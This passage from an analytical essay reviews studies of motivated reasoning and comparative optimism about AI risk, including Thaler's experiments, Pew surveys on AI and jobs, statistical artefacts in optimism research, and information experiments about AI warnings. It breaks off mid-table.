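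Suppose she guessed 50 and is told that the answer is higher. True News would send this message if the answer were above 50, and Fake News would send it if the answer were below 50. She has said that these are equally likely, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and her trust in the source should not change. Someone who guessed 70 would get a message about 70, so differences in prior beliefs do not matter. The general tendency to underweight new information does not matter either, because the message gives her no information about which source sent it.

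In Thaler's model, a motivated person adds one more term to Bayes' rule:

log odds of True News = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio + φ(m_T − m_F).

Here m_T measures how much she would like the message to be from True News, m_F measures how much she would like it to be from Fake News, and φ is her susceptibility to motivated reasoning. A likelihood ratio of 1 has a logarithm of zero, so only her motive can change her answer.

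*The Fake News Effect* reports results from 897 people who preferred one party to the other. On average, they thought a message that suited their party was 9.1 percentage points more likely to be true than one that didn't. The effect appeared on eight of the nine political topics and was larger among stronger partisans. Trust in messages on neutral topics, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. People also placed more trust in messages telling them they had done better than others in the experiment.

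A nine-point gap in trust is a modest distortion. Starting from even odds, a motive that multiplied the odds by 1.2 for a welcome message and divided them by 1.2 for an unwelcome one would put trust at about 54.5 and 45.5 per cent. But a distortion of this size can still help errors persist. People trusted the false messages on political topics about 6 points more than the true ones. If someone's guess already errs in her party's favour, believing a false message would move it further in that direction, while believing a true one would move it back towards the correct answer.

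Participants might have been showing support for their party rather than saying what they believed. To check this, Thaler let half of them revise their guesses, and these participants were more likely to follow a message when it suited their party. Someone who only wanted to make a partisan statement could have done so with their first guess and would have had no reason to move it further.

### Good news about other people

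Thaler (2022), in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, used the same method to test whether people lean towards believing that the world is good for others. The questions covered subjects such as infant mortality, deaths in armed conflict and the survival of children with leukaemia. The answers can be cheering or upsetting, but they have little bearing on participants' own abilities or prospects.

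The 1,521 participants did not trust good news more than bad news. On average, they gave good news a 57.5 per cent chance of being true and bad news 57.8 per cent. After adjustments for the question and other factors, the difference was 0.2 points in favour of bad news, with a standard error of 0.7, which rules out all but a very small average effect. When tested with the same method, people did trust news more if it suited their party (by 5.3 points) or praised their own performance (by 8.5 points).

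On the non-political topics, Thaler found no tendency for people whose first guesses were too optimistic to trust good news more, or for those whose guesses were too pessimistic to trust bad news more, so optimists and pessimists don't appear to have cancelled each other out. In a separate survey of 167 people, 69 per cent expected good news of this kind to make people happier. A pleasant belief about strangers therefore doesn't seem to be enough to produce motivated reasoning, even though a mistake about infant mortality would have almost no consequences for the reader. This counts against the simplest version of the anticipatory utility theory.

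Thaler's method cannot detect wishful thinking that has already shaped a person's first guess. Each message refers to that guess, so a motive that works like a prior, as in Little's model, would not change how much the person trusts the message. The first guesses showed no sign of wishful thinking, since 54.6 per cent were more pessimistic than the truth. But grim news coverage could make people's guesses pessimistic even if they would like to believe the opposite.

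Thaler's result matters most for harms that people expect to fall on others. A surgeon who thinks her own job is safe may be sorry to read that AI will put clerks out of work, but these experiments give no reason to expect that being sorry will make her disbelieve it. An AI catastrophe would harm her too, and Thaler's non-political questions did not threaten the people who answered them. For a risk that everyone shares, concern for humanity may therefore distort beliefs less than fear for oneself and one's family does. Where a view about AI becomes part of a group's identity, the political results suggest that people will trust messages that suit the group, whether reassuring or alarming.

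Climate change is also a risk that falls on everyone, and denying it can give people an excuse not to act. Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024), in *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, tested this idea with 4,000 American adults. One group divided $20 between two organisations that fight climate change. The other group could donate the money or keep it, which gave them a reason to play down the problem. The researchers found no evidence that the second group became more doubtful about climate change. However, $20 is a small incentive, and the result does not rule out denial driven by party loyalty.

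### Do people discount bad news about themselves?

A better-known line of research holds that people take in good news about their own future more readily than bad news. Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011) asked people how likely they were to suffer various misfortunes, told them how often each one happens to people like them, and asked again. People changed their estimates more when the average was lower than their own estimate than when it was higher, which the researchers took as evidence that people discount bad news.

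Shah and colleagues (2016) objected that people with no bias could produce the same pattern. Suppose a woman thinks that 40 per cent of people get a disease but puts her own risk at 20 per cent because she lives healthily. She then learns that the average is 30 per cent. A researcher will class this as bad news because it is higher than her 20 per cent, but for her it is good news because the disease is rarer than she thought. If she still believes that healthy living reduces her odds by the same proportion, she should lower her own estimate to about 14 per cent, and in the researcher's data she would appear to be ignoring bad news.

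Garrett and Sharot replied in 2017 that the asymmetry remains after correcting for the problems critics had raised. Burton and colleagues (2022) then found the same asymmetry with neutral events, which people have no particular reason to hope for or fear. Because the method produces the asymmetry even for these events, its results for events like cancer are poor evidence of wishful thinking.

Engelmann and colleagues also criticise these studies for not varying what people wanted. Experiments on how people respond to news about their own abilities, such as intelligence test scores, have also given mixed results. Thaler cites a study by Sunstein and colleagues that found uneven updating about climate change, but attributes the pattern to people's prior beliefs and counts it among the cases where researchers did not detect motivated reasoning. The evidence that people generally discount bad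 news is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they are worse at recognising a pattern that threatens them.

### How far the results apply to AI

The shock and loss experiments resemble the question of AI catastrophe in that the evidence is ambiguous, the outcome is dreadful, and most people can do almost nothing to change it. Participants in the experiments showed wishful thinking, and it was strongest when the evidence was hardest to read. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that some people underestimate the risk of AI catastrophe because they dread it.

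People in the shock experiment waited up to eight seconds for a painful shock, whereas a forecast about AI may concern events decades away. Someone who feels no anxiety about a distant event doesn't need wishful thinking to relieve it. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that future experiments examine the length of the wait, and whether wishful thinking falls when people can pay to avert the bad outcome. The second question matters for people who work on AI safety, because they may believe they can reduce the danger and so have less need to deny it.

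The kind of judgement also differs. Participants decided alone what they had seen after a brief flash, whereas people form beliefs about AI over months, from articles, conversations and the opinions of people they trust. This gives motives more opportunities to affect the result, since they can influence what people read and whom they believe, but people also encounter objections that the participants did not.

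There is little evidence that the laboratory measure predicts how people view large real-world dangers. In an earlier version of the shock and loss study, Engelmann, LeBreton and colleagues (2022) reported no correlation between people's wishful thinking in the task and their worry about climate change. Worry is not the same as an estimate of risk, so the task might still predict how large people think a risk is.

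Better information may also do less to prevent wishful thinking about AI than it did in the dot experiment. Anyone who counted the dots carefully could find the right answer in well under a minute. Someone who reads more about AI risk may find stronger arguments on both sides and still easily believe what she prefers.

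## Surveys that compare one's own risk from AI with other people's

In surveys, people usually expect AI to affect others more than themselves. Psychologists use the term "comparative optimism" for rating one's own risk as lower than other people's, whether or not the rating is mistaken. Unlike the experiments with shocks and dots, these surveys are about AI itself. But the researchers did not vary what people wanted to be true, and nobody yet knows whose predictions are right.

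### What the surveys found

The pattern is older than today's AI. Pew Research Center's *Public Predictions for the Future of Workforce Automation* (2016) describes a 2015 survey of 2,001 American adults, in which most predicted that robots and computers would do much of the work of humans within 50 years, but few workers expected much effect on their own jobs. CityLab's *The Robots Are Taking Over Someone Else's Job* (2016) puts the share who predicted this wider automation at about 65 per cent. ISHN's *Up to 47 percent of all jobs in the U.S* reports that about 80 per cent expected their own job or profession to exist in its current form 50 years later, and that 11 per cent of workers were at least somewhat concerned about losing their job to automation.

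Pew found a similar gap in 2017. Aaron Smith, who led that study, offered an explanation in Axios' *Americans just don't fear robots* (2017): "For many people, this isn't real until it actually happens to them." If he is right, the gap comes more from difficulty imagining the risk than from wishful thinking.

In December 2022 Pew asked 11,004 American adults more closely matched questions about what they expected from the use of AI in the workplace over the next 20 years (Rainie, Anderson and colleagues, 2023, *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers*).

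| Expected effect | On workers generally | On you personally |
|---|---|---|
| A major impact | 62% | 28% |
| AI will help more than it hurts | 13% | 16% |
| AI will help and hurt equally | 32% | 30% |
| AI will hurt more than it helps | 32% | 15% |
| Not sure whether it will help or hurt | 22% | 38% |

The first row has the largest gap, but a major impact can be good or bad. The rows on help and hurt are closer to a measure of risk, and in those rows respondents were about half as likely to expect net harm for themselves as for workers generally. They were also much less sure about the effect on themselves, but this doesn't explain the gap. Among those who gave a definite answer, about 42 per cent expected net harm to workers generally and 25 per cent expected it for themselves, a difference of 17 points. Some of that difference is easy to justify, because a fifth of respondents had retired.

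Barrera Jimenez, Arroyo Barriguete and colleagues (2025), in *Invulnerability bias in perceptions of artificial intelligence's future impact on employment*, separated the size of the expected impact from its direction. The 201 people they recruited through social media expected AI to affect other people's jobs more than their own, which the researchers call invulnerability bias. But only 31.8 per cent expected the effect on their own job to be more positive than the effect on others' jobs, and the researchers did not find a significant bias of that kind. This fits poorly with the idea that the bias comes from a wish for reassurance, because someone who wants reassurance should care mainly about whether the change will be bad for her, and these people did not generally expect a better outcome for themselves than for others.

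The gap was largest among people in healthcare, law and public administration and smallest among those in technology-related professions. It was also smaller among people who knew more about AI. Barrera Jimenez and colleagues suggest that familiarity with AI makes people less inclined to see the risk as somebody else's. But people in technology may know more about AI and also face more disruption from it, in which case their smaller gap would be accurate.

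A representative survey in Poland covered risks from AI more broadly. Paweł Muniak, a psychologist at SWPS University, discusses it in Poland Insight's *AI Won't Replace Me*. People rated the risk lowest for "you and your close ones", higher for someone in their city, higher still for a citizen and highest for a person in the world. Women saw more risk than men overall, but the pattern was the same for both, and it varied little with age, education or professional status. The article gives no sample size or percentages, so it doesn't show how large the gap is.

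Muniak concludes from this uniformity that the optimism is a general way of organising risk under uncertainty, rather than a product of particular interests or life situations. If so, the optimism is weak evidence for a directional motive, since people with more to fear from AI would have more reason to comfort themselves. The wording may also have contributed, because some people may have taken "someone in your city" to mean "at least one person in your city", and the chance that AI harms at least one person rises with the size of the group.

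Other surveys ask people only about their own risk. *Shaping the Future of Work* (Bracha and Tang, 2025), a brief from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, analyses questions added in December 2024 to a national survey with a panel of about 1,300 household heads. Only 5 per cent of workers were worried about losing their job to AI, and about 11 per cent expected to lose their job, lose income or have to look for other work because of it. About 10 per cent of all respondents thought AI would worsen their finances within a year, and 21 per cent thought it would within one to five years.

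Bracha and Tang report no answers about other workers, so their figures can't show whether people rate their own risk differently from others'. The 5 per cent figure is also not clear evidence of complacency. In another survey that month, only 6 to 7 per cent of people thought they had a better-than-even chance of losing their job within five years for any reason. Judging whether too few people were worried would require data on later layoffs.

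The Boston results contain one possible sign of optimism. In industries where more firms planned to adopt AI, workers more often expected it to make them more productive, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation between firms' plans and workers' fear of losing their job was only 0.37 and not statistically significant. Perhaps workers had noticed that AI was coming and more readily concluded that it would help them than that it would replace them. But so few people feared for their jobs that the figure for each industry probably rests on a handful of answers, and the resulting noise would weaken the correlation.

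The newest study is *Other People's Problems*, a paper for a sociology conference in August 2026. It covers two surveys, one asking people who work in the music industry about AI's threat to jobs and the other asking undergraduates about its threat to academic skills. The researchers predicted that people in both groups would rate their own risk as lower than that of their colleagues or peers, which they propose to call "comparative AI optimism". In the abstract, they report preliminary support for the prediction but give no numbers, and they were still collecting data when they wrote it.

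### How a gap can arise when nobody is wrong

Some of these questions would produce a gap even if everyone knew the future. Suppose AI will transform the work of 28 per cent of workers and barely affect the rest, and everyone knows this and which group they are in. All of them could reasonably say that AI will have a major impact on workers generally, since more than a quarter of the workforce is a lot of people. Only 28 per cent would say it will have a major impact on them personally. The gap would be 72 points, about twice the one Pew found.

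The same reasoning applies to Pew's question about help and hurt. If everyone knew that AI would hurt 40 per cent of workers and help 20 per cent, they could all say that it will hurt workers more than it helps them, but 40 per cent would expect to be hurt themselves and 20 per cent would expect to be helped. Fewer people would therefore expect harm for themselves than for workers generally, and more would expect help, as in Pew's data.

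Pew's 2016 results also don't necessarily conflict. A profession can survive for 50 years while employing far fewer people, and machines can take over much of the work in an economy even if most of that work is in a few large occupations.

Weinstein's method asks people to compare their own risk with the average. In a representative sample, real differences in risk should cancel out, but the 201 people recruited through social media may really be safer than other workers. Harris and Hahn showed in 2011 that even in a representative sample, unbiased answers can look optimistic for three statistical reasons.

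One reason, which they call scale attenuation, is that the answer scale is too short. Consider 100 workers, of whom 80 have a 10 per cent chance of losing their job to AI and 20 have a 60 per cent chance. The average risk is

(80 × 10 + 20 × 60) / 100 = 20 per cent.

A researcher asks each worker whether her risk is below average (−1), average (0) or above average (+1). If all of them know their own risk and answer correctly, 80 say −1 and 20 say +1, so the mean answer is

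(80 × −1 + 20 × 1) / 100 = −0.6.

The researcher expected a mean of zero and concludes that these workers are optimists. But 80 of them are 10 percentage points below the average and 20 are 40 points above it, so the differences add up to zero. The scale doesn't show that the minority is four times as far from the average as the majority.

A longer scale helps only in part. On the usual scale from −3 to +3, the 80 safer workers might say −1. The others would have to say +4 to balance them, but they can go no higher than +3, so the mean is −0.2. The mean falls further below zero when the event is rarer. Harris and colleagues use the example of lung cancer, which about 6 per cent of people in Britain get. If people knew for certain whether they would get it, and answered +3 or −1 accordingly, their mean answer would be −0.76. Harris and colleagues also cite a study in which people appeared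 more optimistic on a scale from −4 to +4 than on one from −100 to +100.

Small samples can also make unbiased people look optimistic, because such samples are more likely to include too few members of a minority than too many. Harris and Hahn call this "minority undersampling". A random sample of ten people from a large workforce with the same mix as the example would contain two high-risk workers on average. It has a 38 per cent chance of containing fewer than two and a 32 per cent chance of containing more. The errors cancel out over many samples, because those with too many high-risk workers can be further from the true proportion, but more studies will look too optimistic than too pessimistic. The effect hardly matters in a survey of 11,004 people.

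The remaining artefact, base rate regression, comes from people's guesses about the average. A risk can't be lower than zero, so mistaken guesses about a rare event tend to be too high. Suppose 5 per cent of workers will lose their jobs to AI, but everyone believes the figure is 10 per cent. Each worker has some evidence about her own case, such as whether her employer is buying AI software. This evidence is worrying for 80 per cent of those who will lose their jobs and 20 per cent of those who won't.

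By Bayes' rule, a worker with the worrying evidence, which has a likelihood ratio of 4, raises her estimate of her own risk from 10 per cent to about 31 per cent. A worker without it lowers hers to about 3 per cent. Because the true rate is only 5 per cent, 23 per cent of workers have the worrying evidence, and the mean estimate of personal risk is 9.2 per cent. A researcher who only compared this with the workers' 10 per cent estimate for the average worker would call them optimistic, although they overestimate their own risk by almost a factor of two.

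### Looking for optimism after removing the artefacts

These artefacts depend on how common an event is, whereas wishful thinking depends on whether the event is good or bad. Both predict that people will rate their own chances of rare bad events as below average. For rare good events, such as winning national recognition, wishful thinking should lead people to rate their chances as above average, whereas the artefacts push the mean rating below average.

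Harris and colleagues used this difference in the first of their five studies. They asked 102 female undergraduates at Cardiff University to compare their chances of 40 life events with those of the average female student in their year, on a scale from −5 to +5. Most of the events came from Weinstein's list, but they made the good ones rarer, for example by replacing living past 80 with living past 90. The mean answer for bad events was −0.32, the usual result. For good events it was −0.46, so the students also thought good events were less likely to happen to them than to others.

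The students' beliefs about how common an event was explained 58 per cent of the variation in answers between events. Their beliefs about how much control people had over it explained another 6 per cent, which is reasonable, because someone who takes precautions does have a lower risk than average. How much they wanted the event explained no further variation. Across all five studies, Harris and colleagues found no optimism after controlling for the artefacts. In two of the studies, people overestimated the likelihood of severe outcomes relative to neutral ones, which is the opposite of wishful thinking.

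People may still be optimistic in some cases. The results of the first study would also fit egocentrism, which Weinstein's second study had pointed to. This is the habit of overlooking other people's chances, and it can arise without wishful thinking. Engelmann and colleagues, however, used a different method and found that threats distorted what people saw. Harris and colleagues' work undermines the inference from a comparative gap to a motive. Several studies of AI make or suggest this inference by calling the gap optimism or invulnerability bias.

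A better survey would ask a representative sample of workers to estimate the percentage of workers who will lose their jobs to AI and their own percentage chance of losing theirs. Percentages would replace the short scale, although people could still misjudge the average. Researchers could then follow the same workers for several years and compare both estimates with what happened.

### Ford's test with heavy users of AI

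In *Substance or Spectacle?* (2026), George Ford of the Phoenix Center, a policy institute in Washington, looks for evidence about motives without knowing anyone's true risk. He accepts that the size of the gap can't show bias, because some workers may be right to think they are safer than most, so he asks whether people who use AI a lot connect its effect on others with its effect on themselves more closely than people who use it little.

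His data come from Pew's survey of December 2022. He kept 5,145 employed people who had answered the relevant questions. Of these, 71 per cent expected a major impact on workers generally and 40 per cent expected one on themselves. He counted people as heavy users if they reported using AI several times a day or almost constantly. With the symbols simplified, his model is

P = a + t·S + u·H + v·(S × H) + controls,

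where P is 1 if a worker expects a major impact on herself and 0 otherwise, S is the same for workers generally, and H is 1 for heavy users. The controls include industry, age, income and education. The number t is what Ford calls the translation rate for light users. It is how much more likely a light user is to expect a major impact on herself if she expects one on workers generally. For heavy users the rate is t + v, so v measures the difference that heavy use makes.

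Ford also reweighted the light users to match the heavy users on all the controls. His model then predicts the following shares of workers who expect a major impact on themselves.

| Expects a major impact on workers generally? | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|
| No | 8.6% | 8.8% |
| Yes | 48.7% | 59.1% |
| Difference (translation rate) | 40.0 points | 50.3 points |

The translation rate is therefore about 0.40 for light users and 0.50 for heavy users. With Pew's ordinary weights, the rates are 0.39 and 0.51. Ford's introduction gives 0.41 and 0.51. His discussion of the results describes a rise from 0.49 to 0.59, but those figures are the predicted shares in the "Yes" row, not translation rates. The difference between light and heavy users, about 0.10, is statistically significant, and it barely changes when Ford drops the controls or lets each control have its own effect on the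 rate.

Ford compares three explanations of the gap. If people discount their own risk because it seems abstract, using AI should make the risk vivid and raise the translation rate. If they engage in motivated reasoning, he argues, heavy users should reassure themselves with the flaws they have seen in AI, which would lower the rate. If people have a fixed habit of thinking themselves safer than others, use should not change the rate. The rate was higher among heavy users, so he concludes that the data fit the vividness explanation better than motivated reasoning.

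Ford's prediction about motivated reasoning is open to dispute. Kunda thought that people can reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a respectable case for it, and Engelmann and colleagues found the most wishful thinking where the evidence was hardest to interpret. If so, people who have barely used AI can most easily believe that it won't affect them, and experience would make that belief harder to hold. Motivated reasoning could then produce the higher rate among heavy users that Ford counts as evidence against it. Heavy users may want reassurance more, as he suggests, but they also have more evidence to contend with, and the theory does not predict which will matter more.

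Another problem is that Ford describes people who expect a major impact as concerned, but Pew's question did not specify whether the impact would be good or bad. In the same survey, slightly more people expected AI to help them personally than to hurt them. A designer who looks forward to doing twice as much work with AI would count as concerned in Ford's analysis. Heavy users are probably keener on the technology, so some of their extra "concern" may be enthusiasm.

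"Heavy use" is also a doubtful label. *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (Kennedy, Tyson and Saks, 2023), which reports on the same Pew survey, describes this measure as how often people think they interact with AI. A later questionnaire (Pew Research Center, 2025) includes the question "Just your impression, how often do you interact with artificial intelligence (AI)?" The examples of AI in the 2022 survey included spam filters, playlist recommendations and fitness trackers, so someone could interact with AI almost constantly in this sense without ever asking it to do any of her work.

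How often people said they interacted with AI also depended on whether they recognised it. Kennedy and colleagues asked people six questions about where everyday products use AI. Of those who got all six right, 44 per cent said they interacted with AI at least several times a day, compared with 12 per cent of those who got two or fewer right. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than three weeks before the survey ended, so many of Ford's heavy users were probably people who knew that their email used AI. Ford imagines them as workers who have seen AI tools make mistakes and make things up, and so can judge whether AI could do their jobs.

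Even with a better measure, heavy users might face more disruption than other people. Ford admits that his industry categories are too broad to rule this out, but he thinks two findings are evidence against it. Most heavy users worked outside technology and professional services, and among people who expected no major impact on workers generally, heavy use made no difference to the impact they expected on themselves. If heavy users were more exposed, he argues, they should expect more impact on themselves whatever they think about other workers.

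That last argument is weak, because being in an exposed job matters only if AI turns out to be powerful. A translator who thinks AI is overhyped will expect it to have little effect on anyone, including herself, even if a powerful system could easily do her work. If she thinks AI will transform the economy, she has more reason than a plumber to expect it to transform her own job. Real differences in exposure should therefore appear mainly among people who expect AI to have a major impact on workers generally, as they do in Ford's table.

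His other results suggest that people's answers partly reflect their situations. Among people with the same view of AI's impact on workers generally, those in information technology were about 16 percentage points more likely than those in hospitality to expect a major impact on themselves. Workers aged 65 and over were 20 points less likely to expect one than those under 30, which makes sense because the question covered the next 20 years.

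Ford ends by suggesting that inexperience keeps the gap open and that it will close as more people use AI. A survey from a single week can't show this, because it did not follow anyone from light to heavy use. Some people may also use AI more because they already think it matters to their work. An employer could test the idea by giving an AI assistant to randomly chosen workers and asking everyone the same questions several months later. Without such a test, Ford's paper is evidence that two beliefs are more closely correlated in one group than in another, but it provides little evidence about motives.

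### When the risk falls on everyone

This kind of comparison is impossible for human extinction, because everyone would die. The gap between people's beliefs about their own jobs and other people's jobs therefore does not show whether they underestimate the chance of extinction. Someone who wrongly thinks her own job is safe may still assign a high probability to extinction.

A survey could still check whether people's answers about extinction are consistent. Suppose a young man says there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone within 20 years and a 2 per cent chance that it will kill him in that time. Unless he expects to die of something else first, he has contradicted himself, because "everyone" includes him. Many such answers would be good evidence that people exempt themselves from dangers they acknowledge, though they would not show whether people did so out of dread or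 carelessness. Someone who answered 1 per cent to both questions and someone who answered 50 per cent to both would each pass this check, even though at least one of them must be badly wrong about the risk.

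## Experiments that tell people about AI risks

In an information experiment, researchers randomly choose who reads a message about AI, then compare the answers of people who read it with those of people who did not. Because the choice is random, a difference between the groups shows the effect of the message. However, Little's equivalence result implies that such a difference is poor evidence about motives.

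Readers who hardly react to a warning may be in denial, but they may also distrust its source, have strong prior beliefs, or have paid little attention. Readers who believe the warning but carry on as before may have reasons for their behaviour that the warning does not affect.

### Telling people that AI will arrive soon

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people worry more when they read that advanced AI will arrive sooner. In March 2024 they randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI", which could replace workers ranging from software engineers to nurses. The forecast year was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The fourth group read no forecast.

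The abstract of *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025) reports that shorter AI timelines generally did not increase people's concern about job loss or their support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Taken together, the three timeline forecasts raised concern about unemployment caused by technology but didn't change people's policy preferences.

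A later press release, UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), is inconsistent about the dates. It describes people as slightly more anxious when the date was closer, but also reports that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. Even if the second statement is right, it does not show that the distant date worried people more than the near ones. With roughly 600 people in a group, two forecasts can have almost the same effect and only one reach statistical significance.

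Denial could explain why the nearer dates were no more alarming, since people dread a closer threat more and so have more reason to disbelieve it. But distrust of the forecasts explains the result just as well. Suppose a woman with no wish to avoid the truth expects transformative AI in 2070. If she reads the 2060 forecast, she finds it fairly credible and moves halfway towards it, to 2065. If she reads the 2026 forecast, she finds it far-fetched and moves only a tenth of the way, which also takes her to about 2065. The more frightening forecast changes her estimate no more than the milder one. Menon and Zhang also suggest that the 2060 forecast may have seemed more credible.

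Another experiment could help separate these explanations by giving some people a cheerful forecast with the same dates, such as AI curing most cancers by 2030. If people doubted the cheerful and the threatening forecasts equally, the date would probably be the reason for their doubt. If they doubted only the threatening one, denial would become more plausible, although they might have better reasons to expect cures than job losses.

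The unchanged policy preferences are weaker evidence of denial than unchanged worry would be, because someone can expect to lose her job and still oppose a basic income if she dislikes the taxes it would require. Zhang found something similar in three experiments before today's chatbots existed. Making people more aware of workplace automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it (*No Rage Against Machines*, Berkman Klein Center, 2019).

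### Warnings about extinction

Critics of warnings about human extinction often argue that these warnings distract people from the harm AI is already doing. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American, between February and June 2024. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a catastrophic threat to humanity. Other groups read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

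The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, they lowered the rated impact of those harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this result narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of tests, and the larger third experiment found no such effect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, counts the study as evidence against the idea that such warnings distract individuals from present harms, but notes that they could still affect funding and regulators' attention.

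The headlines raised readers' ratings, which is evidence against the idea that people are so afraid of extinction that they refuse to hear about it. Such a refusal should have left the ratings unchanged or lowered them. Readers may still have reacted less than the evidence warranted, and some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

The question's wording also let people give a high answer and remain optimistic. It asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, so someone could answer that AI was likely to be capable of destroying humanity while believing that it never would. Hoes and Gilardi recognised that this question might mix up likelihood and impact, so they later asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. In the third experiment, people thought existential risks were less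 likely than present harms but rated the impact of the two about equally.

That second rating is odd, since extinction would be far worse than biased software. Perhaps people avoided thinking through what extinction would mean. But a ten-point scale could produce the same result, because someone who gives mass unemployment an 8 can rate extinction at most two points higher.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) propose that a motive, "mortality avoidance" (a reluctance to think about death), is one reason why extinction warnings have not mobilised the public. The researchers, some of whom work for an advocacy group, argue that people become more concerned when messages focus on jobs, relationships and mental health, and they tested messages on 1,063 people. Comparing messages can help a campaign choose one, but it can't isolate the effect of the fear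 of death, because a warning about unemployment also sounds more probable than one about extinction and is easier to picture.

### Arguments for hope and for alarm

If people reason towards comfort, they should accept reassurance more readily than alarm, so experiments that present both are more informative. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2024 survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read one of three versions of a statement about automation and AI by a fictitious politician, while a control group read none. The optimistic version predicted higher productivity and new jobs, the pessimistic version predicted worse working conditions and fewer jobs, and the balanced version combined the two.

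The pessimistic statement raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Battiston and colleagues found that the optimistic statement reduced the demand for intervention only among initial pessimists, while the pessimistic and balanced statements raised concern about job losses mostly among initial optimists. If people accepted only what suited them, each statement should instead have worked best on those who already agreed with it.

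This counts against the idea that people simply reject unwelcome arguments, but the choice of measures could also explain the result. One of the main measures was whether people mentioned job losses when explaining their view of government intervention. Many pessimists would have mentioned them anyway, so a pessimistic statement could not change their answers much.

The statements did not significantly change people's estimates of their chance of losing their own job to technology within five years. The politician talked about the economy as a whole, so even people who believed the statements would not have learned which jobs were most at risk. Denial would also explain the result, and it would fit the surveys in which people expect AI to affect others more than themselves.

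Inattention is an unlikely explanation, because readers had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue, and 58.7 per cent made no mistakes. But this requirement may have skewed the sample. The control group ended up with 3,304 people and each of the other groups with about 2,700. If people were equally likely to be assigned to each group, more must have dropped out of the groups that had to study a statement, and those who remained may have been unusually patient or interested.

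About two months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining differences in policy preferences. They think the statements briefly brought certain arguments to mind rather than taught people anything. People who want comfort might also forget a warning on purpose, but that would not explain why the effect of the optimistic statement disappeared too.

Scientific information can also reassure people. *The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2024) surveyed people in the United States and Germany, most of whom saw digital technologies and automation as a major threat to overall employment. Information about the likely effects on the labour market reduced these concerns, although the response depended on what people already believed. People thus respond to both alarming and reassuring messages, but these experiments can't show whether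 they respond more readily to the reassuring ones, because nobody has matched the two kinds of message for strength.

### Beliefs that change while plans stay the same

*Beliefs About Bots* (Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar, 2025) describes an experiment in which German tax advisers appeared to accept a warning and then do nothing about it. People who do this may seem not to have really believed the warning. The 1,736 participants, who mostly ran or worked in small firms, estimated what share of the core tasks in four occupations a computer could already do. Randomly chosen participants then saw their estimates beside figures from the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency. The table gives these figures and the average change in belief among participants who saw all four.

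| Occupation | Institute's figure | Average rise in estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Tax clerk | 100% | 13.1 points |
| Certified tax assistant | 80% | 12.2 points |
| Tax adviser | 62% | 9.1 points |
| Auditor | 57% | 9.3 points |

Almost all participants' initial estimates were below the institute's figures. This was nearly inevitable for tax clerks, because the institute's figure was at or near the maximum of 100 per cent, but 97.7 per cent of participants also gave an estimate below its figure for tax advisers.

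Brüll and colleagues found that participants' "learning rate" was lowest for tax advisers, the occupation of nearly all of them. The rate measures how much the information reduces the influence of people's earlier estimates, not how far their beliefs move, so a low rate is not necessarily a sign of self-protection. Suppose two people start at 20 and 50 per cent and are shown a figure of 62 per cent. If each moves a fifth of the way towards it, they end at about 28 and 52, and their estimates are closer together. If each adds 9 points, they end at 29 and 59. The gap between them is then unchanged, so the learning rate is zero even though both raised their estimates.

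On average, participants raised their estimate for their own occupation by about as much as their estimate for auditors, so there is little sign that they resisted raising it for their own jobs. Estimates for clerks and assistants changed more, perhaps only because participants saw higher figures for those jobs. Brüll and colleagues suggest that participants may also have had firmer views about highly skilled work, or seen it as too complex to automate.

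The information did not detectably change the firms' plans to hire or dismiss staff over the next three years, or their job advertisements. However, the information raised expected profit growth by 2.6 percentage points and made firms more likely to plan training and to consider adopting AI. The participants therefore seem to have believed what they read and to have had other reasons to keep their staff. Tax clerks were scarce, with more than 3.5 vacancies in Germany for every unemployed clerk in 2023. Several participants also explained that clients want to talk to a person. Because the law largely fixes the fees, a firm gains from automation mainly by using its clerks to serve more clients. The institute's figures also measure what a computer could do, not what firms will automate. An owner who expects higher profits may also welcome automation, in which case wishful thinking would lead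 him to overestimate it.

In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh told American workers how likely job loss was in their occupations. This changed the workers' preferences on taxation and government handouts, but not their intentions to protect themselves. According to the abstract of another version of the paper, workers were no more inclined to retrain or switch occupations, although they reported being more likely to join a union. They may have found it comfortable to support new policies while avoiding the thought that their own careers were ending. But retraining takes time and money, and a worker who expects AI to threaten many occupations may not know which one to train for. Joining a union also helps protect a job, so the workers' greater willingness to join one is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were in denial.

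### A question with a correct answer

None of these experiments had a standard for how much an unbiased person should have changed their beliefs. *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy* (Hemesath and Tepe, 2025) came closest to a direct test because it asked people to read a table that had a correct interpretation. It reports two preregistered experiments with 1,692 and 2,464 German adults.

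In the first experiment, participants saw a table of results from a supposed survey of parking permit applicants and chose which way of processing applications had the better rating. In one version, the table contained the first three columns below.

| Who processed the application | Satisfied | Dissatisfied | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised clerks | 348 | 98 | 78% |
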